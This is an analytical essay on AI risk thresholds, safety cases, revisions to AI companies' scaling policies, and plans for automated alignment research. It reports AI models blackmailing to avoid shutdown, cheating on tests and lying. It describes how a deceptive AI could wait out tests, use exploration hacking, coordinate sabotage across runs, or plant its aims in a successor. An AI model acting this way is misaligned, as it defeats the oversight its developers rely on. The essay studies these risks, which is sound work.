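They run 10,000 trials and see no failures. An AI with the ordinary fault would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of this result, so they can nearly rule out that fault. A safe AI and a deceptive one would both pass every time. The chance that the AI is deceptive is now 10 of the remaining 55 percentage points, or about 18%. The tests were worth running because they cut the total chance of a bad AI from 55% to 18%, but three million more tests of the same kind wouldn't lower it any further.

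Developers can do better if the AI sometimes fails to recognise a test. If it mistakes one test in 1,000 for a real opportunity and acts on it, 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. The AI's best defence is to wait for an opportunity that nobody could have faked, in which case testers will learn little from even very good imitations.

### When a 50% risk could be worth taking

Yudkowsky's bar allows 50 million times as much risk as Russell's ceiling allows in a year. Much of the difference comes from what each expects to happen if nobody launches the AI. Russell compares AI with the background risk from asteroids. In 2022, Yudkowsky compared it with a world in which somebody else soon builds an AI that kills everyone. He thought that even if all the leading developers held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both computer chips and software stopped worldwide.

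The table compares the risks of launching an AI and of waiting. The launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the risk of waiting is set at several assumed levels. In the middle column, an AI that turns out to be safe also stops anyone else from building a deadly one. In the last column it doesn't, so people who survive the launch still face the same danger from others.

| Risk if nobody launches this AI | Total risk after a launch that ends the danger | Total risk after a launch that doesn't |
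|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 97.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% | 55% |
| 1% | 50% | 50.5% |

The launch nearly halves the danger for someone who thinks waiting is 95% likely to end in disaster, but multiplies it by five for someone who puts that risk at 10%. In the last column the launch always makes things worse, which is why Yudkowsky requires an AI powerful enough for a pivotal act. His standard tolerates a very high chance of disaster but demands a great deal of what the AI must be able to do safely. A harmless chatbot might meet Russell's ceiling, but it would fail Yudkowsky's standard because it couldn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

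Developers can also delay the launch. Suppose that each year of delay carries a 2% chance that someone else's AI kills everyone, while safety research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk. If the launch risk starts at 50%, developers should wait about eleven years, until it has fallen to around 16%. The total risk, including the danger of waiting, is then about 32%. But if the yearly chance of disaster from someone else's AI is 10%, waiting a year slightly increases the total risk, and developers should launch at once. The strictness of the standard therefore depends mostly on an estimate of what rivals will do.

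That estimate is easy to abuse. Whitworth reports that one AI company's chief executive told Russell that no company could leave the race because its rivals would replace it. If each company bases the risk of waiting on what it expects the others to do, they can all justify launches that none would consider if it had no rivals.

Governments might also lower the risk of waiting. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. If he is right and governments are willing, launching an AI at a 50% risk would be indefensible. HSE accepts that people may tolerate different risks in peace and war, and Yudkowsky's bar resembles a wartime limit. Companies that use it have to show that there is a comparable emergency and that they aren't helping to cause it.

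### Whether 51% is most of the way to safety

Soares thought that developers who could make a powerful AI safe with 51% probability could easily make it much safer, just as taking the majority answer over many runs makes a circuit that is right 51% of the time much more reliable.

Majority voting works for the circuit because its errors are independent and a wrong answer does no harm before people count the votes. It doesn't work for a single irreversible launch of a superintelligence, because there is only one run and nobody would survive if it went wrong.

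The two probabilities also measure different things. The circuit gets 51% of its runs right, whereas the AI's 51% mostly reflects its developers' uncertainty about whether the design is sound. If it is unsound, every copy has the same flaw, so a vote among 10,000 copies would still have only a 51% chance of being right. Repeating irreversible launches lowers the odds further, because people have to survive all of them. If they launched ten different AIs in turn, each with an independent 51% chance of being safe, they would have about a 0.1% chance of surviving all ten.

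But developers can check a design more than once before launch, which gives some support to Soares's looser claim that anyone who reached 51% would already understand most of the problem. Suppose a design has a 51% chance of being sound, and a check passes every sound design and catches 90% of unsound ones. A design that passes has a 91% chance of being sound, and passing a second, independent check raises that to 99%. So Soares could be right if developers have several good checks that fail for different reasons. If all the checks rely on the same mistaken theory, or a deceptive AI can pass all of them, a second check adds almost no confidence.

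Bridges are a counterexample to the idea that most of the difficulty lies in reaching a 50% chance of success. Dalrymple and colleagues recount that most bridges built in the 1870s survived the decade, but engineers needed a better theory to make collapses rare. Even if Yudkowsky is right that developers who got the risk below near-certainty could soon get it under 5%, a 5% risk is still five million times what Russell would allow in a year.

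Some researchers doubt that developers will face a single irreversible launch. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, the researcher who quit his safety job, has written that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, Transformer reports. He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive to build, improve slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly from one to the next. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. That would give them the repeated trials that Soares's comparison needs. But developers have so far made their mistakes with systems too weak to kill everyone, and Leike also says that they are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet.

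## Whether safety cases and company safety rules hold developers to a standard

AI companies' own safety rules specify what the company must do or argue once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Such a rule is a standard only if a model can fail it and the company then holds back a failing model it wanted to release.

### How a safety case works

A safety case starts from one top claim, such as that a model used in a particular way won't cause a catastrophe. Its writers break this into smaller and smaller claims until each one can rest on evidence such as test results, a proof or a survey of experts. At every step they have to argue that the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. If they say that an AI is safe because it can neither escape nor sabotage research, they must explain why it couldn't do serious harm in some other way. Buhl and colleagues also list "defeaters",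 statements that would undermine part of the argument if true, and a finished case has to answer each one. A reviewer can then reject the case by pointing to a particular gap.

Safety cases are used when a regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its plant or aircraft meets it. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in one popular diagram format. The approach suits AI because nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules for it. But the people making the argument usually want to reach a particular conclusion.

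In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people responsible for it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years. They treated the work as a paper exercise and missed the design flaws behind the fire, which he thought a careful job would have found.

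### The debate sketch, claim by claim

The 2025 sketch is a good test of whether a safety case for AI could do better. It covers a research agent that developers train through debate and run in an offline data centre, and its argument needs four claims.

| Claim | What would support it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI has learned to play the debate game about as well as possible** | A proof that players this good can exist at a realistic cost, and signs that further training no longer helps | A way to show that the AI isn't avoiding strategies it doesn't want its trainers to reward |
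| **An AI that plays this well is nearly always right** | A proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as an impossibly long procedure that checks every argument, and trials of the human judges | Evidence that small errors in the AI's probabilities won't change its answers, and judges without serious systematic biases |
| **Its error rate stays low in use** | Continual retraining on the work it is actually doing | A substitute for retraining where a single error could be disastrous |
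| **So few errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome** | A study of how many bad actions effective sabotage would take | Assurance that separate runs can't work together |

The largest gap is in the first row. An AI learns only from strategies it tries. If it never tries a certain honest counterargument, its trainers can't reward that counterargument, and training may level off while the AI is still dishonest. Buhl and colleagues call this "exploration hacking". They have several ideas for detecting it, but no reliable method. They think it is the main way training could settle on the wrong behaviour, though they admit this is "mostly a hunch" and leave the evidence box blank.

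The claim about sabotage depends on arithmetic. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and at most 0.1% of them are bad, which allows about 10 bad actions. Buhl and colleagues can't tell which actions these will be, so they assume the agent chooses the most damaging ones. If it takes at least 50 bad actions to sabotage a piece of research without anyone noticing, a single run is safe. But five runs that could coordinate would have 50 bad actions, so the developers reset the data centre after every run. Even then, copies of the same AI might settle on the same plan without communicating.

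(These numbers are only illustrative. Buhl and colleagues give none.)

No current system could pass this test, and Buhl and colleagues identify the evidence that current systems would lack. In that respect the sketch is the opposite of the Nimrod safety case. But it is a research proposal, and it binds no one unless a company or government makes it a condition of going ahead.

### What safety engineers object to

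Supporters of safety cases for AI often cite their record in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues, who come from that tradition, reply that the record is relevant only if AI researchers adopt the methods behind it. They think most have not. The safety case for an aircraft engine begins with its design and continues until it is scrapped. People trust the engine because of engineering decisions made along the way, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". AI researchers usually start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because their tests found nothing wrong.

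They also find mistakes in how researchers build the arguments. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that an AI poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The omission matters because a reviewer needs to see that argument in order to disagree with it. Other researchers recommend reviewing a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues point out that Britain's defence ministry considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

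The main criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch. Its central evidence is about how developers train the AI, and the sketch requires them to keep retraining it while it is in use. But the sketch assumes they have already built a powerful language model to train, whereas a safety case in the older sense would also cover the decision to build one.

Feakins and colleagues discuss a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who thinks that writing safety cases has bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They respond that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start of development. That is a fair description of good practice, but Greenblatt is worried about what people do when their job is to show that something is safe, and the Nimrod's engineers worked in an industry where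 good practice was well known.

The older methods are also hard to apply to extinction. Engineers usually weigh the probability of a harm against its severity. Feakins and colleagues accept that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would be unacceptable. They instead apply the British rule that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets a "risk owner" go ahead when the cost of further precautions would grossly exceed their benefit. If the risk owner is an AI company and the risk falls on everyone, the company is left to make the hardest judgement, which is whether further precautions are worth their cost.

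### How the companies changed their rules

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar rules within months. Anthropic called its policy a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats this commitment. Under that version, the company would pause training, or in an extreme case delete a model, if it couldn't protect the model well enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability, "High" and "Critical", and requires safeguards for each. A model could fail either company's rules. Both companies had revised their rules before these versions and have revised them again since.

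| Change | Earlier condition | New condition | Was a model close? | Company's reason | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, October 2024** | Full tests every three months, with a sixfold safety margin | Tests every six months, with an informal estimate in place of the margin | No, by its own account | Frequent tests were rushed, and nobody could measure the margin | It had just missed both requirements |
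| **OpenAI, April 2025** | No release if the risk was above "medium" after safeguards | Release of "High" models with sufficient safeguards, and an exception if a rival has released a similar model | It expected one soon | A sharper focus on the most important risks | No stated level of confidence in the safeguards |
| **Anthropic, May 2025** | Protect models from theft by nearly all insiders | Leave out insiders with access to the systems that hold the models | Yes, the safeguards took effect that month | Theft by a few employees would add little risk | The timing |
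| **Anthropic, February 2026** | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Publish an assessment of the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it | Yes | Pausing alone could leave the world less safe | It makes the release of a model with unacceptable risk more likely |
| **OpenAI, August 2026** | Halt work on a "Critical" model until OpenAI has specified safeguards for it | Continue some work under new safeguards, and rewrite the framework | Yes, Astra | The old framework was too narrow | OpenAI set the standard with the model already in hand |

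The closest parallel to NASA's turbine blades is a set of seemingly minor changes that Anthropic made in October 2024. Reviewing its first year, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it then doubled the interval between rounds. It had also promised a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the level of danger, measured in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which records the reasons for every revision, explains that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

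NASA also lost a safety factor that it couldn't meet. Anthropic behaved better in one respect, because it published its own lapses, which it judged had posed minimal risk. Longer intervals may well have produced better tests, but being unable to measure a margin is normally a reason to leave a larger one. By the tests described earlier, Anthropic lowered this part of its standard.

The May 2025 change is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that people with little expertise who wanted help with a biological weapon were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy, so protecting the model against theft by a few privileged employees made little difference. That argument would hold even if the protection were easy to provide. But Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month it first had to meet it, and outsiders can't tell whether the company would have found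 the argument as convincing a year earlier.

The best evidence that the policy worked also comes from that month. Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that its models would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Without waiting for proof that they would, the company applied the stricter safeguards it had developed to comply with its own rule, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic (2026) says the policy made safeguards a requirement for launching a model, which pushed its staff to build them faster.

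### The promise to pause

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, at which a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case", much like a safety case, showing that it had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy, dropping the threshold, the duty to write an affirmative case, and the promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

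Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less than it had hoped. One company could not provide all the protection it would eventually need against theft by the most capable states. Its main argument was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

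Holden Karnofsky, one of the sceptics who questioned Yudkowsky in 2013, led the rewrite. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report his view that the biggest change was moving away from the implied promise to pause. They also write that the old policy had accidentally given the company a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company into very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

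Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it was better to admit that a promise wouldn't be kept than to leave the promise in place, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The old promise was also weaker than it sounded. In 2023 a footnote allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". From 2024 it could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

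Anthropic has replaced the old condition with a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers models that the company uses only internally as well as those it sells, which is an improvement, since an AI could sabotage its developer's research before any customer sees it. In some ways it is what Greenblatt wanted, an assessment of risk rather than an argument for safety. But the report sets no condition that a model must meet. Anthropic could conclude that the risk from its models was high and still go ahead if it thought the benefits were greater. If its reasoning relied heavily on what competitors were doing, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose the board, would also have to approve. The policy requires an outside review if a model is "highly capable" and the company has cut important information from the public report.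 Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to require one.

The new threshold for "highly capable" is also much higher than AI R&D-4. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example of doubling, if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain. The company revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model would not meet the second condition if AI greatly accelerated research but other obstacles kept the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic says it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace doesn't show. This is a reasonable definition of runaway acceleration, but the old threshold would have required an argument for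 safety much sooner.

Anthropic still recommends most of the dropped requirements for the whole industry, and it doesn't say they were unnecessary. In an appendix, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. So the requirement returns when meeting it would do little harm to Anthropic's competitive position, as one would expect if the company had lowered its standard under pressure. To its credit, Anthropic says much the same. It could have defined the higher levels of protection so that they were easy to reach, but it declined because this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

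Under version 3.4, Anthropic has kept the safeguards it already had, and it promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs no more. But it lowered its standard for models more dangerous than those it had, which are the models at issue in the debate about superintelligence.

### The first model that OpenAI rated Critical

OpenAI's April 2025 change to its safety rules was partly a change in what its risk levels mean. The old scores took safeguards into account, so a model with a dangerous ability and good safeguards could count as "medium" risk. The new thresholds apply to the ability alone, and OpenAI then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. This accounts for some of the shift Fortune (2025) reported, from refusing to release anything above "medium" risk to considering the release of models with "high" or even "critical" risk.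 But OpenAI did loosen its rules by making an exception for models like those a rival has already released. A second dangerous model may add less risk than the first, but the exception lets the least careful company decide what the others may do.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the revision introduced stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the revision for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and for addressing misaligned models inside the company. It objects that the framework hardly mentions how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complains that the framework applies only to named and measurable threats. OpenAI closely tracks an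 ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and deception by an AI may be among the hardest dangers to measure.

The 2025 framework listed no safeguards for the Critical level. It only required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified some. OpenAI had to apply that requirement sixteen months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

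OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI let some work on Astra continue under stricter security but kept a significant amount paused, and it reported great cost and delay. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. The rating meant that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would restrict the strongest hacking tools when it released the model more widely. By December the public could use a version of Astra.

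OpenAI slowed development after a model failed its test, which is the clearest evidence that such rules can constrain the companies that write them. It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework required it to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard, but OpenAI did some of that work while part of development continued. The new security requirements could be read as the missing standard, in which case the development that met them was allowed, though OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

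Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023. New evidence is a good reason to revise a rule, and the measures OpenAI announced in August were stricter than its earlier practice. But both OpenAI and Anthropic had left the safeguards for their most dangerous level largely undefined. A company that does this has to write the hardest part of its standard when it already has a valuable model that needs those safeguards.

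Google DeepMind's rules have become stricter in some ways and looser in others. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, the company said that if a model approached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, it would pause further development or deployment or take extra steps to keep the model below that level. The February 2025 version required a satisfactory safety case before the general release of a model that had reached such a level. In the same version, the company said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since one company's safeguards would do little to protect society if the others had none. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large deployments inside the company, which is part of what Feakins and colleagues ask for.

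### Mythos and restraint without a rule

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Anthropic released a version with more safeguards in June. Its head of product management called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

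Anthropic's policy set no threshold for hacking, although this looks like a safety rule at work. The 2025 version only listed hacking as an ability to watch and mentioned limited access and gradual release as possible responses. The February 2026 rewrite removed that passage, and two months later Anthropic did roughly what the passage had suggested.

Anthropic gave up sales by not releasing Mythos to everyone in April, although no rule required it to hold the model back. This counts against a purely cynical view of the company. But outsiders may learn little about a company's standard from its restraint. Nobody could have accused Anthropic of breaking its policy if it had released the model to everyone, and other companies can't learn from the policy how dangerous a hacking model must be before they should keep it private.

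### Rules for every developer at once

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary frameworks into legal duties. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union's code of practice has similar provisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit both, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Such laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own rules, but they don't settle how strict those rules must be. They also give companies a reason to commit to less, since they can be punished for breaking their commitments.

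In November 2026 the heads of two leading companies asked for more regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the leading companies shape the rules in their own favour.

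The power to block training addresses the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its promise. If the government could stop every developer, none would fall behind competitors in the same country by stopping. Williams and Freund had argued that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic was obliged to push for such rules. A waiting period, by contrast, can't rule out a model, because every model eventually passes it, but it gives evaluators time to find a reason why a model should fail.

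On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their proposal is closer to Yudkowsky's 2008 rule than anything in OpenAI's framework, because a developer that couldn't show adequate safeguards would have to stop. How strict the proposal is depends on what counts as adequate and who decides.

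They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one. The better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published his company's figures and offered to cooperate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that limiting it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, because this can make a model far more capable without improving its prediction of text. A model made dangerous by its training could therefore stay within a limit based on perplexity alone.

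## Whether aligning superintelligence was postponed or dropped

Company safety rules mostly cover existing models and those a company expects to build soon, whereas Yudkowsky's 2008 requirement was about superintelligence. Some developers plan to deal with superintelligence later, with the help of AI. If they carry out that plan, they will have postponed the requirement rather than dropped it.

### Leike's plan

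Jan Leike of Anthropic set out such a plan in January 2026 in *Alignment is not solved*. "Our job is not to align superintelligence directly," he wrote. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, because it would be so much smarter than the people overseeing it.
2. Developers only need to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as good as human experts at alignment research, and align it well enough to trust it with the work more than they trust themselves.
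3. Experts can check what this AI does, because it works at their level and in their own field.
4. If humans could work out how to align superintelligence, so could an AI that is as good at research as they are.
5. Today's models are close to that level and will reach it in small steps, so developers can improve their safeguards along the way.

Early in 2025, Leike was much less hopeful. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most leading models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. He wrote a worried memo to his colleagues, which he now says has not held up.

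Automated audits changed his mind. In an audit, one AI tries to make the model misbehave, for example by putting it in a situation where it could prevent its imminent shutdown by harming someone. Another AI then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Anthropic also wrote training material to reduce "agentic misalignment", in which a model does something harmful on its own initiative, such as blackmail. The rate of agentic misalignment was "essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

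A model might pass an audit because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic removed some training data that was making Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, and the model ended up both less suspicious and better behaved, which is good evidence that the improvement was real. The figure of zero shows that developers can remove a fault once they know what to look for, but it is less informative than the audits because Anthropic had trained against that particular fault.

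Leike says that the hard problem is unsolved. He writes that once people can't understand what a model is doing, improving its alignment will feel like raising its score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". His team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", where nobody can easily say which answer is right, and made little progress. Alignment research is one of these tasks, but he argues that many parts of it have measurable results, and that models could make up for poor judgement by trying a great many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

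The fourth step does not account for time. Human researchers have not solved the problem in two decades. Copies of an AI could work faster, but they could also speed up the development of more dangerous AI. Leike acknowledges that AI has begun to automate AI research and that people may not have long to work out how to align superintelligence.

### Errors that every copy shares

A reader of Leike's essay thought Leike had overlooked how science corrects itself. Research groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work, but copies of the same AI might all miss the same mistake, so a second copy's approval would add little.

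The reader added that nobody could check for these mistakes separately. An AI that writes research code constantly decides what to plot or which patterns to mention, so a subtle error of judgement could enter anywhere. Such errors may also become more common as AI moves beyond what humans have written about, because it would have fewer examples of good work to learn from and its training would depend more on which answers people happen to prefer.

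One experiment gives this objection some support. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, much as humans would have to guide a superintelligence. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker model, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The nine copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

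*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that copies left to choose their own direction soon converged on a few ideas. When the researchers gave each copy a different starting point, even a vague one, the copies explored more widely and got better results. Converging on the same ideas is therefore a real problem with a simple remedy. That remedy might not make the copies notice different mistakes, though, and this experiment had an objective score to catch bad ideas. Even with that score, some copies tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick that answer and ignore its teacher. The best honest method made no significant difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system.

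A test that Anthropic reported in August 2026 came closer to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap between the early version's scores on alignment tests and perfect scores, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. In related experiments on smaller models, the methods Claude developed still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it had used to develop them.

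A weaker model can make a stronger one behave better in ways that existing tests measure. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvement would last through long further training on other tasks, and the tests couldn't cover failures too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test for them. A monitoring AI also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most attempts, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal them, but warns that this may not hold for later models.

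### Steam engines and moon landings

Two months before Leike's essay, his colleague Evan Hubinger looked at much the same progress in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) and was still very worried, though he was not pessimistic about current models. If he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what a typical human would.

Hubinger uses a scale of difficulty drawn up by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic. In ascending order, its levels include trivial, as hard as inventing the steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, and as hard as solving P versus NP, an unsolved question about the limits of computation. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, Hubinger thinks the problem is about as hard as the steam engine and expects them to succeed. One critic doubts that they would manage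 even this unless they and governments took extinction more seriously. Hubinger thinks alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that little of the evidence so far rules this out.

The audits can't easily show whether alignment is easy throughout or becomes hard only with superhuman AI, because simple fixes would probably work on weak models either way. Suppose the fixes had a 95% chance of working on today's models in the first case and an 80% chance in the second. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely, and then saw the fixes work, should become only 54% confident that alignment is easy throughout.

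Hubinger gives two reasons why the hard part of alignment may still be ahead. Developers can still read a model's work and tell whether something is wrong, but they won't be able to do this reliably with an AI smarter than they are. The misaligned models they have found so far were also easy to catch. In early 2024, he estimated the chance that each of three causes of misalignment would be catastrophic.

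| Possible cause | Estimate in early 2024 | What had happened by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning to predict text produces an AI with harmful aims of its own** | 5–10% | It looked increasingly unlikely, and he lowered his estimate to 1–5% |
| **Training by reward brings out a harmful character that the model has learned to imitate** | 10–15% | It had happened, but the models gave themselves away |
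| **Training on long real-world tasks rewards the pursuit of power** | 20–25% | Developers had done too little of this training to find out |

A model that blackmails people is probably imitating the evil computers of fiction. As models improve, Hubinger expects training to favour a character based on the model's best guess about how a real superintelligence would behave. A misaligned character of that kind would hide its misalignment much better. He worries most about the last cause, in which an AI that learns to run a business for years learns to gather money and influence. If it also has aims of its own, it has a reason to fake good behaviour, and once it succeeds, there is no visible bad behaviour for further training to correct.

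He calls the automated researcher "a very good plan" but doesn't think it lets humans skip the hard parts. Developers would have to align the automated researcher first, which might require solving some of those parts. They would also have trouble judging its work on problems they had never studied, and the researcher might not have time to finish in a race.

### Whether failures will leave time to learn

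Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in a reply to Hubinger that developers can fail many times and learn from it. He also proposed a chain in which each aligned model helps to align the next, which is only slightly smarter. He cited an earlier experiment in which people working with an imperfect AI assistant successfully supervised a stronger model.

Critics pointed out that the humans in that experiment were better than the AI at some parts of the task. In one version, the humans had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words. The AI could read the whole story but understood it less well than they did. An AI that is better than people at everything wouldn't need their help in this way, and they would be less able to check it.

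Every model in the chain also has to align its successor. If each had an independent 95% chance of doing so, ten handovers would all succeed only about 60% of the time. Developers could do far better if they noticed each failure and tried again. Hubinger thinks the handovers may get harder, because AI progress is exponential and the gap between one model and the next keeps growing. Another participant answered that the gap is roughly constant on some common measures. Success depends on how hard it is for a model to supervise its successor, which neither kind of measure captures.

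Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try, meaning the first attempt at which failure would be fatal, also applies to this chain. A weaker AI never has a real chance to defeat its makers, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it had one. Soares used the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become general. He expected alignment not to generalise with them, so that much of what had kept the AI safe would stop working.

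Hubinger agrees with Garriga-Alonso that no new model is likely to be able to take over the world by itself. But he thinks developers could still get only one chance, because they will use each model to design its successor. A misaligned model could secretly give the successor its own aims and leave any takeover to that more capable AI. It might only need to reverse the result of a few experiments, which takes little reasoning and might leave no trace in what it writes. If so, the automated researcher could be the first critical try, well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Leike's plan would then depend mostly on its third step, since the plan works only if people can tell honest research from slightly dishonest research.

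Leike, Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso all think current models are fairly well aligned. They disagree about whether that success will carry over to an AI that people can't check, or one with a real opportunity to get its way.

### Cheating in late 2026

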